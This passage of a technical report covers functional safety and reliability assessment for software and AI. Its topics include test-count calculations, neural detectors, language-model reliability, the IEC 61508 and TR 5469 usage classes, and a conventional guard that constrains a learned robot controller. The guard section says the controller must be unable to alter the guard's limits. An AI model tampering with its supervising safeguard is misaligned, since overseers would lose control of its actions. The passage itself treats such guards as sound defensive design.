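Testing more often would not have helped, because the test itself left the switch disabled. Lifting the lever at the next test could make the switch respond normally, so the plant would record another pass. With no recorded failures, a Bayesian update would lower the estimated failure rate and could justify a longer test interval. Analysts can add a term for mistakes made after testing, but only if they recognise that the mistake is possible. Even then, the usual assumption that such mistakes are rare slips would be wrong if the people doing the work did not know the padlock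 was necessary.

With the gauge, by contrast, ordinary record-keeping could have exposed the problem. It stuck 14 times in 102 days, a rate of about 50 times a year. The depot LOPA studies that HSE later collected commonly assumed about 0.1 control failures a year. The two figures measure different things, because a sticking gauge causes an overflow only if it sticks during filling and nobody notices. But a 500-fold difference should have prompted somebody to ask whether the assumption held for this tank.

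### Where control systems go wrong

HSE had already looked for patterns in such accidents. Its *Out of Control* (1995, revised 2003) examines 34 incidents involving control systems in various industries and assigns each to the stage at which the primary cause arose.

| Stage | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |
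| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 21% |

Specification errors were the largest category, with 15 incidents, most of which came from an inadequate description of what the system had to do. A proof test can't reveal such a mistake if the test follows the same specification. Changes after commissioning were the second-largest category, so a system with a sound original design could still have an incident after it was modified.

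The sample is too weak to apply these percentages to control systems in general, although people often quote them that way. HSE cautions that 34 incidents are too few for the results to have much statistical significance. Even if the incidents were a random sample, the true share for specification could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. They were not random, because the sample included only incidents that came to HSE's attention. Failures that a plant found and repaired without an accident were unlikely to be included, as were the many occasions when a system worked.

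The study also can't show what share of failures is random, because it has no category for random hardware failure. An accident that began with a broken component is counted under the stage where someone could have prevented it. Assigning one primary cause to each incident also hides combinations of causes. Buncefield would probably fall under operation and maintenance, although the design of the switch made the mistake easier to make. The study is more useful as a list of the stages where prevention can fail than as a way to correct a calculated PFDavg.

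A random failure rate also leaves out deliberate attacks, such as the one in 2017 when intruders tampered with the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. An attacker can choose when to disable a function and can disable its backups at the same time.

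## Can software be given a failure probability?

The logic solver's failure rate of 0.02 per million hours covers its circuits but not the program they run. A program that fails on one input will fail on it every time, so it can seem that the program is either right or wrong and can't have a meaningful failure probability.

### The operational profile

A failure probability still makes sense because the inputs arrive by chance. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, adds that nobody knows which of them trigger a fault. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that a system meets in use. If P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and F(x) is 1 when the program fails dangerously on x and 0 otherwise, then

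PFD = Σ F(x) × P(x)

Suppose the trip's program discards sudden jumps in the pressure reading as electrical noise, and a control valve springing wide open causes such a jump.

| Demand | Share of demands | Does the program trip? | Contribution to PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rise in pressure | 90% | Yes | 0 |
| Fast rise | 9.8% | Yes | 0 |
| Sudden jump | 0.2% | No | 2 × 10⁻³ |

The program ignores every sudden jump, but its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is only 2 × 10⁻³ because one demand in 500 is a jump. At a plant where jumps make up 5% of demands, the same program would have a PFD of 5 × 10⁻², 25 times as high. A program's failure probability therefore depends on how often each kind of demand occurs where it is used.

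*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that this PFD differs from the hardware's PFDavg, which measures unavailability. A program that restarts between demands has zero unavailability even if it responds wrongly to some of them. The designer has to add the program's PFD to the hardware's. With two valves tested yearly, the trip's total would be 3.2 × 10⁻³ + 2 × 10⁻³ = 5.2 × 10⁻³, and it would narrowly miss its target. Testing the valves and the transmitter more often would not reduce the program's share.

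The number of faults in a program is a poor guide to its PFD. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once every 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

### How IEC 61508 assigns a SIL to software

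Part 3 of IEC 61508 lists software development techniques and calls for stricter ones at higher SILs, but it does not require anyone to measure a program's PFD. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, calls this approach "production excellence". IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 keeps it, with a mandatory annex on selecting techniques and another annex that relates them to systematic capability, which grades a device's development from 1 to 4.

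A logic solver with systematic capability 2 is suitable for a SIL 2 function if the plant follows the manufacturer's safety manual. The grade does not mean that anyone has observed the solver's program failing less than once in 100 demands.

Aviation takes a similar approach. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the guidelines for aircraft software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead base the required rigour of development on how severe a failure would be.

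IEC 61508 does allow for measurement. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that Part 3 of the standard recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for validating SIL 4 software. Part 7 warns that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Do the methods deliver the reliability?

Khlaaf calls the effectiveness of conventional methods for safety-critical software well established, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found little hard evidence for it. They thought it reasonable in principle to require stricter practices for more critical software, but nobody had systematically recorded the results, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Users of IEC 61508 did not even agree on what reliability they could claim for a program built with the methods for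 a given SIL.

The same two researchers had earlier calculated how much a good record could show. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), they consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past projects. For someone who starts with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next project succeeds is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

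After ten successes, the estimated probability that the next project will succeed is 92%. Reaching 99.9% takes 998 successes. The calculation treats all projects as equally difficult and assumes somebody has confirmed each success. For a very strict reliability target, confirming even one success could take longer than the product's service life.

Formal proof is the strictest of the methods, but it shows only that a program agrees with a formal description of what the program should do, and that description may not match the plant. For example, a program could be proved to discard every sudden jump, as specified. Specification was also the largest category of causes in HSE's study of 34 control system incidents.

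In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini proposed that following good development practice is evidence that a program may have no dangerous faults, because most of the recommended practices aim to avoid or remove faults altogether. They call the probability that a program has no such faults its probability of perfection. Following the practices does not show that a program with faults fails less than once in 100 or 1,000 demands, although the SIL tables link them to figures of that kind.

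### How many tests a claim needs

A plant can instead test the finished program on simulated demands. If the PFD is p and the demands are independent, the probability of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the PFD is below p, the plant needs enough tests that a program with a PFD of p would pass them all at most 5% of the time. With α for that 5%, the requirement is

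n ≥ ln(α) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small p this is about 3 ÷ p.

| PFD to support | Tests without a failure | Time at one test per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻³ | 598 | 10 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 3 weeks |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 7 months |

The trip's target of 5 × 10⁻³ covers both the hardware and the program, so 598 tests would be enough only if the hardware never failed. With two valves tested yearly, the hardware leaves 1.8 × 10⁻³ for the program, which takes about 1,660 tests to demonstrate. With one valve tested quarterly, it leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴, which takes about 15,000.

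Passing the tests puts an upper limit on the PFD but does not show that the program has no faults. The program that ignores sudden jumps would still pass 600 tests about 30% of the time. Conversely, a program with a PFD of 10⁻³, five times better than the trip's target, has a 45% chance of failing at least one of 598 tests. Correcting the fault then produces a new program. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad correction can reduce reliability by any amount, so a cautious operator would restart the test count from zero.

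Zhao lists the conditions behind the formula:

- The test demands follow the operational profile. If the simulator never produces a sudden jump, a million passes reveal nothing about jumps.
- The tests are independent. Replaying one recorded pressure rise 600 times amounts to a single test.
- The program and its configuration do not change, and the program starts each test from the same state.
- The testers recognise every failure. If they overlook half of the failures, 598 apparent passes support a PFD of only 10⁻².

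Good testers looking for faults deliberately break the first condition by concentrating on difficult and suspicious cases. Zhao notes that such tests can still contribute to an estimate if the testers know how much more often they chose each kind of case and correct for it. Since 1993, faster computers have made it practical to run large numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that the main doubts then shift to whether the simulator is realistic and whether the testers judge each result correctly.

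### The limit of one failure in a billion hours

For a function that works continuously, the plant counts failure-free hours, T, instead of demands. To support a failure rate of λ, it needs

T ≥ −ln(α) ÷ λ

Showing with 95% confidence that software meets a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 2 in continuous mode, takes about 340 years of testing. Showing that it meets 10⁻⁹ per hour, the usual limit for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft, takes about 340,000 years.

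The limit is this strict because a fleet flies so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that, at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, which implies roughly 100 million flight hours. Even if the fleet flew all of them without a failure, the record would support a claim no better than 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 30 times the limit.

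Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways to shorten the testing, but running many copies at once is not enough. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would have to run for 114 years before testers could expect a single failure.

Another approach is to extrapolate from how a program improves as programmers remove its faults. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections. But later faults cause failures less and less often, so they take longer to find. For the six programs in the experiment, finding just the last fault that must be removed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

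Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times.

They also calculated what a failure-free record is worth to someone with no prior opinion about the program. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is

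t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must first run for a billion without failure. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours must have more or less believed that figure before testing.

Both papers concern extreme reliability in software that runs continuously, and their argument is much weaker for a protective trip. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing could show that a system meets the aircraft target if it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. The high-pressure trip faces a demand about once in 100 years. If 3,000 tests support a PFD of 10⁻³, the program would cause a rupture at most once in 100,000 years, or about 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the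 estimated demand rate is right, two days of simulation can support that claim because the program is needed so rarely.

Littlewood and Strigini object to being credited with a universal limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They also note that requirements have become even less attainable. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a PFD of 10⁻⁷, and the one for a proposed later reactor needed 10⁻⁹.

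### Several versions of the same program

If separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority, it should fail only when at least two versions fail together. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the system's failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without that assumption, it could be anything up to 10⁻² per hour.

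John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams don't copy each other, because some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other versions are more likely to fail too.

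Redundant valves have the same problem, but engineers can estimate β for valves from hundreds of recorded failures. Two versions of extremely reliable software would almost never fail together during a test, whether or not their failures were independent. If shared failures occurred once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show none. The testers might then conclude that the versions were independent, and claim a reliability hundreds of times better than the real one. To rule this out, they would have to test the pair for as long as they would test a single program.

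### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testing and good development practice each support only limited claims, so assessors would like to combine the two kinds of evidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires them to state how likely they thought each possible PFD was before the tests. Few people can justify such a detailed opinion, and its details can determine the answer.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, who makes only one or two limited statements, such as "I am 90% confident that the PFD is below 10⁻⁴". Many detailed opinions are consistent with such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result after the tests.

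Suppose the assessor wants 95% confidence that a program's PFD is at most 10⁻³. In the least favourable case, a program that meets the 10⁻⁴ goal only just meets it, and one that misses the goal has a PFD barely above 10⁻³, which makes it as hard as possible to detect. If θ is the initial confidence in the goal, the confidence after n passes is

θ(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − 10⁻³)ⁿ]

| Initial confidence that the PFD is below 10⁻⁴ | Failure-free tests needed |
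|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs little more than a quarter of the 2,995 tests that the simple formula requires. One who starts with 95% needs none, so the result depends heavily on whether the initial figure is justified.

The gain is larger if the program may be perfect. If θ is now the probability that it has no dangerous faults, the probability that it fails on the next demand after n passes is at most about

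(1 − θ) ÷ (2.7 × θ × n)

With θ at 50% and 600 passes, this is 6 × 10⁻⁴, well within the program's share of the two-valve trip's budget. But the assessor would need records showing that about half the programs developed the same way have no dangerous faults, and Littlewood and Strigini found such records missing.

According to Zhao, researchers also have methods for correlated tests, uncertain operational profiles and evidence from a program's earlier versions. Strigini (2025) sees a benefit in writing the argument out formally even when the result is disappointing, because doing so can expose an outlandish claim and show what evidence would support a more modest one.

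### A runway-sign detector

A neural network that recognises images learns its behaviour from examples. Once trained, it can be as deterministic as any other program, and its failure probability is defined in the same way. But its developers can't plausibly claim that it may be perfect.

Pai derives requirements for such a network in a system that warns pilots who taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The system backs up the pilot, who should see the sign anyway. Under the system's safety target, the detector may miss a sign in at most one in 5,000 taxi operations (2 × 10⁻⁴).

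The network examines 12 camera images during the approach, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If misses are independent and each has probability p, the probability of failure is

Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the target when p is 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. On paper, a network that misses one image in ten is good enough for a system that may miss one sign in 5,000.

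The developers would need 26,393 independent images to measure the network's miss rate to within 0.012 (half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124) with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error.

Pai acknowledges that the 12 images from one approach are not independent. If dirt or glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. Suppose one sign in 100 is so faded that the network misses it in every image, while it detects all the others every time. The network then misses 1% of images, a tenth of the allowed rate, but the system also misses 1% of signs, which is 50 times the target.

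Pai answers that developers should use the independence assumption only to set the requirements, not to verify them. They have to test the complete detector on realistic image sequences. By the zero-failure formula, directly supporting 2 × 10⁻⁴ takes about 15,000 separate approaches without a missed sign. The requirement for single images is a useful goal for developers, but meeting it does not replace those tests. Pai's analysis also leaves out false detections.

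BMW faced the same problem when it assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams without the driver watching. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the assessment and illustrates the benefit of redundancy with an invented example, in which a car brakes when two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. If the sensors fail independently, these data support a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Showing the same probability by testing the complete system would take about 100 times as many encounters.

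The example uses a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It is more plausible that these sensors miss things independently than that three cameras would. But if 8% of each sensor's misses were shared, as with the shutdown valves, shared misses alone would occur about 15 times as often as the calculated failures.

### Can a test set represent the world?

Collecting 15,000 approaches is possible, but they must also represent the approaches that aircraft will make in service. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that developers of image recognition can rarely meet this condition. Goldman and Tsotsos estimate that a camera could take at least 10⁴⁰⁰ different photographs at a resolution of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels, so any collection contains only a tiny fraction of them.

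A few thousand randomly sampled images would support the same claim whether the population contained a million images or 10⁴⁰⁰. But developers usually collect images from the internet or take their own, and both methods favour some scenes over others. If easy images are more likely to be collected, the network's score will be too high, and adding more images from the same sources will not correct it.

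Goldman and Tsotsos show that even if developers tested half of all possible images, a correlation of 0.1 between an image's chance of selection and the network's success on it would make the result no more informative than a random sample of 100 images. Nobody can calculate this correlation from the collected images alone. Image classifiers also did worse on new test sets that researchers had assembled in the same way as the originals, which is direct evidence of the problem.

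The argument shows that a test set cannot guarantee a low error rate, but not that the measured rate is usually far from the true rate. Goldman and Tsotsos also accept an exception: all the X-rays a hospital takes in a year can serve as a random sample of its future X-rays, if the equipment and patients stay much the same. An airport could record every aircraft's approach to its signs in the same way. The evidence would cover that airport, and applying it to another would require assuming that the two are similar.

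The high-pressure trip is easier to test for the same reason. Its program reads one pressure signal, and engineers know the main ways that signal can rise. They may still overlook the sudden jump, but they have far fewer conditions to consider than someone who must anticipate every combination of weather, light, dirt and paint.

### What the design of a network determines

If testing cannot establish a failure probability, developers might rely on strict development methods, as IEC 61508 does for ordinary software. Khlaaf argues that this works only if a system's design determines what it does. Developers design how a model learns, but this doesn't determine what it learns. A team could follow every recommended practice for writing the training program and still get a network that recognises ships by the water around them.

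Many of the usual checks also lack an equivalent for learned models. Engineers can read the trip's program line by line and find the instruction that discards sudden jumps, but a network has no such instruction to find. In 2023, Khlaaf judged that equivalents of static analysis and formal verification were missing or still in development. She wants developers to extend the strict methods to the history of the training data, and to define the system's intended operating conditions before they assess its risks.

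Khlaaf also rejects measuring software safety through random failures, as engineers do for hardware, because doing so is infeasible and does not reveal design mistakes. This does not necessarily contradict Zhao, because operational testing treats only the inputs as random. Khlaaf's objection about design mistakes still applies, since a PFD of 10⁻³ means about one failure per thousand demands but does not identify the cause.

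### Language models

Large language models make each condition for statistical testing harder to meet. Zhao mainly argues that their reliability depends on who uses them and for what. In one study he cites, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. The model would be wrong 13% of the time for a user who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second, and 41% of the time if those proportions were reversed.

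A language model may also respond differently to the same task after a trivial change in format, whereas a calculator can ignore the spaces in a sum. Zhao cites an experiment in which changes that left the meaning intact shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older Meta model, by up to 76 percentage points. An operational profile for a language model therefore has to include how people phrase their requests as well as what they ask for.

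It is also harder to judge a language model's answer than to check whether a valve closed, because people may disagree about whether an answer is acceptable. Some testers use a second language model as the judge, but it can be biased. Answers within a conversation influence each other, so 2,000 answers may carry much less information than 2,000 independent tests.

Zhao's remedy is to make narrower claims. His example is a customer-support service that handles billing disputes. The company would accept the service only if it could be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice or the disclosure of private data. If tests gave an estimate of 1.8% with an upper limit of 2.9%, the company would have to reject the claim, even though the estimate is below 2.5%. These figures are invented, and nobody has yet tested Zhao's complete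 method.

Such a claim would apply to one version of the service, including the model, its instructions, the documents it can consult and its filters. Zhao cites research that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. A company that had collected 3,000 failure-free conversations to support a failure probability of 10⁻³ would have to show after each update that the old conversations still counted, or collect new ones. Zhao suggests light monitoring between full rounds of testing, so that a company does not have to repeat every test for each release.

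Zhao excludes deliberate attacks from these claims. An attacker looks for inputs on which the model fails and sends those, so the frequency of such inputs in ordinary use no longer predicts how often the model will fail.

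## What do functional safety standards allow AI to do?

Most established functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). This technical report, known as TR 5469, contains guidance but no requirements. The next edition of IEC 61508 refers to the report's terms.

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. An AI system can carry out a safety function or part of one, for example by deciding when to close the shutdown valve. A conventional safety function can protect people from equipment that AI controls. Engineers can also use AI to help develop a safety function.

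### Usage levels

TR 5469 divides these uses into levels by how the AI could affect safety. The table's examples apply these levels to the high-pressure trip.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the running safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A neural network decides when to close the shutdown valve |
| A2 | Part of the running safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network warns technicians that the line to the transmitter may be plugged |
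| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | An AI tool writes the program that the logic solver runs |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases to engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller regulates the vessel's pressure |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network forecasts gas sales on a separate computer |

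ISO/IEC notes that a diagnostic function at level A2 may be critical to safety or only one minor contributor among many, so the level alone does not show how much depends on the AI. The plant relies heavily on the network's warning if it is the only way to discover a plugged line between proof tests.

Level C includes AI that changes how often the safety function has to act. The vessel's LOPA uses a pressure control failure rate of once in ten years. If a learned controller failed once a year, the trip's highest allowed PFDavg would fall from 5 × 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is in the SIL 3 band. The same two-valve design, with a PFDavg of 3.2 × 10⁻³, would no longer be good enough.

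### Technology classes

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether engineers have suitable methods for showing that it is safe.

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify the properties the technology needs and find additional methods to demonstrate them.
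- Class III: engineers know of no set of properties and methods that would be sufficient.

A short formula that estimates pressure from temperature and the amount of gas in the vessel could be class I, even if a computer fitted its constants to plant data. Physics predicts the relationship, and an engineer can check every term. The runway-sign detector could plausibly be class II, because its developers can specify what it must detect and test it on realistic approaches. A general-purpose language model that decided whether to shut down a plant would be hard to place in any class but III at present. The boundaries depend on the available methods, so research could move a technology into a lower class.

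For technology that cannot meet existing standards directly, ISO/IEC proposes examining three stages separately. These are data acquisition, knowledge induction and output generation (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*). For the runway-sign detector, they correspond to collecting the images, training the network and running it in the aircraft. Developers select the properties that matter at each stage and set acceptance criteria for them. For example, they might require the images to include faded signs and the trained network to keep working in glare.

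A system that continues to learn in service is harder to assess, because its behaviour moves away from what the developers tested. ISO/IEC warns that continued learning can also give too much weight to common situations and too little to rare but critical ones. This is a particular problem for protective functions such as the high-pressure trip. The trip faces a demand about once in 100 years, so a network that learned from the vessel's daily operation would have almost no examples of a demand to learn from.

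### What Edition 3 of IEC 61508 covers

The IEC draft scope for Part 1 of Edition 3 includes class I software. It also includes class II in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, but does not list class III. IEC mentions classes II and III in the draft scope of Part 3, on software, but does not explain there how the standard applies to them.

The final drafts do not appear to add development requirements for AI. IEC describes the change to Part 1 as a clarification of its scope. The related new requirements it cites concern human factors and security, and it refers to external guidance for the rest. According to IEC, Part 4 adds definitions of the three classes, but IEC's list of significant changes to Part 3 does not mention them. A company that wants to use class II technology will therefore depend on TS 22440.

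That document, which has three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples, was still in preparation in 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body, lists Part 1 as a project and states that engineers should use it with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 1 covers the same three uses as TR 5469 and adds AI tools that verify safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, the entry for Part 3, shows that the comment period on a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. If Edition 3 appears in early 2027 as expected, it may refer to requirements that are not yet final.

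ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the proposal for Part 2, says that a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series. The guidance will apply to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, give details on machine learning, and consider how security threats can affect safety.

A note in the IEC draft of Part 1 allows engineers to apply the SIL concept to hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. This is reasonable, because a processor's circuits fail in the same ways whatever program they run. But the resulting SIL would cover only the hardware, so a processor could meet the SIL 3 limit for random failures while running a network that misses one sign in 100.

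### A guard around a learned controller

Engineers can avoid many of these difficulties by keeping AI out of the safety function and using conventional safeguards to constrain it. ISO/IEC lists several such designs, including mechanisms that switch to another controller when they detect a problem, and a supervisor that keeps the system within fixed limits. A supervisor for a robot arm could work as follows.

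1. The learned controller proposes the arm's next movement.
2. The guard measures the arm's speed and its distance from the nearest person, using its own sensors.
3. If both values are within fixed limits, the guard lets the movement continue.
4. If either value is outside its limit, the guard cuts power to the motors and applies the brakes, whatever the controller proposes.

The high-pressure trip already works this way, because it responds to high pressure whatever the cause. A plant could replace the vessel's ordinary pressure controller with a neural network and keep the same trip, as long as the plant recalculated the demand rate and the trip still met its target.

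Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a guarded design that the German research institute developed for the technology company Hitachi. In a simulation, a robot arm had to carry a workpiece to a target while a worker entered the shared space in various ways. The arm's motion planner had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), which does not guarantee safe movements.

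The researchers started from a general list of AI risk factors and identified those that affected this system. They then added measures that protect, monitor and check the planner during operation. These measures form an "AI Safety Envelope", which is meant to turn an unreliable component into a reliable subsystem. The institute says the envelope implements the architectural measures in TR 5469.

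Fraunhofer IKS ran 10,000 simulated scenarios and measured how often the arm finished safely and how often it completed its task. Each safeguard improved safety, and using all of them improved it more than any one alone. The envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely by itself, but the researchers judged the resulting loss of productivity acceptable.

These tests support the claim that the envelope made the simulated robot safer, but they do not establish a SIL or a failure rate for a robot in a factory. Even if all 10,000 scenarios had ended safely, they would show only that the failure probability is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per scenario at 95% confidence, and only for workers who behave like the simulated ones. A SIL claim would also require assessing the sensors, logic and brakes that carry out the protective action, including their hardware failures.

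The interventions are overcautious partly because the rules are simple. Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, the guard takes 0.1 seconds to respond and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to stop the arm. In that time the arm travels about 0.2 metres, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers about 0.5 metres. The guard therefore has to act when the arm and the person are still about 0.7 metres apart, even if the person is about to turn away. A less cautious guard would have to predict what the person will do, which would make it more complex and harder to assess.

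A guard must also be able to measure the hazard and reach a safe state in time. A laser scanner can detect that something has entered a robot's workspace without recognising what it is. A car on a public road cannot stop for every object near it, so it has to distinguish a pedestrian from a plastic bag. If the guard needs a neural network to do this, the AI is inside the safety function again, at level A1.

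The guard needs its own sensors, because dirt on a camera it shared with the planner could cause errors in both at once. The controller must also be unable to change the guard's program or limits, because it could otherwise remove the protection.

### Road vehicles

Carmakers have to address AI in safety functions more directly because cars increasingly depend on learned perception. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers both AI that provides a vehicle function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism. According to the document, applications vary too much and the technology is changing too quickly for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable risk. So each project needs its own assurance argument, a structured case that the AI is safe enough for its particular use.

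The specification separates two kinds of risk. Malfunctions, such as a faulty processor corrupting a camera image, come under an extended version of ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard derived from IEC 61508. Functional insufficiencies come under an extended version of ISO 21448. A network has a functional insufficiency if, for example, it overlooks a pedestrian carrying a large box even though every component works as intended.

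ISO relates its guidance to the classes and usage levels of TR 5469 but does not use them as formal categories. It considers ISO 26262 sufficient for some AI technology, which corresponds to class I. The specification also covers re-evaluating the assurance argument while vehicles are in service, and revalidating and reapproving a model after retraining.

This approach lets carmakers use technology for which IEC 61508 has no complete set of requirements. Its weakness is that the result depends on how critically someone examines the argument, and two companies could offer quite different evidence for similar functions. More detailed rules may follow. ISO (2026) lists proposals registered in February 2026 for two new parts of the specification, one on definitions and concepts, the other on general requirements.

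### Railways

Railways have been more restrictive. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, report that the industry currently uses AI only in applications that are not safety-critical, because of its strict standards and regulations. For example, railways use neural networks to predict when track equipment will need maintenance. By contrast, the functions that set safe routes and control train speed on the Copenhagen Metro require SIL 4, and managing the doors requires SIL 3.

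Alstom's researchers argue that AI models typically aim for an accuracy of 80% to 99%, far below what a SIL requires. The comparison is loose, because accuracy is measured per prediction, while a SIL limits dangerous failures per hour. But even at one prediction an hour, a detector with 99% accuracy would be wrong 10⁻² times an hour, a million times the upper limit for SIL 4. Not every error is dangerous, and a system can reduce errors by combining many predictions, as the runway-sign detector does, though this helps less when the predictions share the same errors.

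Lefebvre Renard and colleagues propose several ways to narrow the gap. One is a robustness certificate, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input x will not change the model's output f(x):

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ smaller than c

If c is too small for an image, the system can switch to a fallback or ask a person. The certificate shows only that the answer is stable. If the model has classified a signal incorrectly, a large c means it will give the same incorrect answer for similar images.

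Another proposal is to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system may work. In a factory example cited by the Alstom researchers, a model inspects welds in images rotated by no more than 30 degrees either way and shifted by no more than 5 millimetres. Software can check each image against these limits and stop using the model outside them. Unlike an operational profile, the domain does not specify how often each condition occurs, so it cannot give a failure probability by itself. Extending the domain after retraining is slow and expensive.

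Explanations of a model's decisions are weaker evidence. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that explanation methods applied after training only approximate the model's reasoning and can misrepresent it when inputs are correlated. For now, they consider models that people can understand directly, such as decision trees, the only safe way to get trustworthy explanations. Such models are also the easiest to place in class I.

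### EU rules for machinery

European law allows learned safety components in machines but requires independent assessment. The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. It has a special category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The requirement also covers machines with such systems built in, but only for those systems.

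Manufacturers may assess many other machines themselves, but for this category they must involve an independent assessment organisation, known as a notified body, even if they have followed the relevant European standards. The regulation sets no maximum failure probability for the component. Its wording clearly covers a component that keeps learning after sale, but it is less clear how it applies to a network whose training ended in the factory.

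The regulation also requires that self-evolving control systems with some autonomy not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at any time. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.

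These rules favour the guarded design. If a conventional guard provides all the protection, a robot's learned planner does not itself ensure a safety function, so it does not appear to need independent assessment under this category. The manufacturer would still have to show that the guard keeps the robot within its permitted space.

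## How have researchers proposed to budget an AI agent's authority?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as a shop's payment system. Its authority is the set of actions it may take without a person approving each one. The high-pressure trip has very little authority because it can only close a valve. An agent with access to a payment system could make thousands of different payments, so its owner has to decide which ones it may make without approval.

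Several papers from 2026 propose a budget for this authority, but they use the word for different quantities. Suppose an agent pays 1,000 refunds a day, pays 1% of them wrongly and loses $50 on each mistake. The expected loss is

1,000 × 0.01 × $50 = $500 a day

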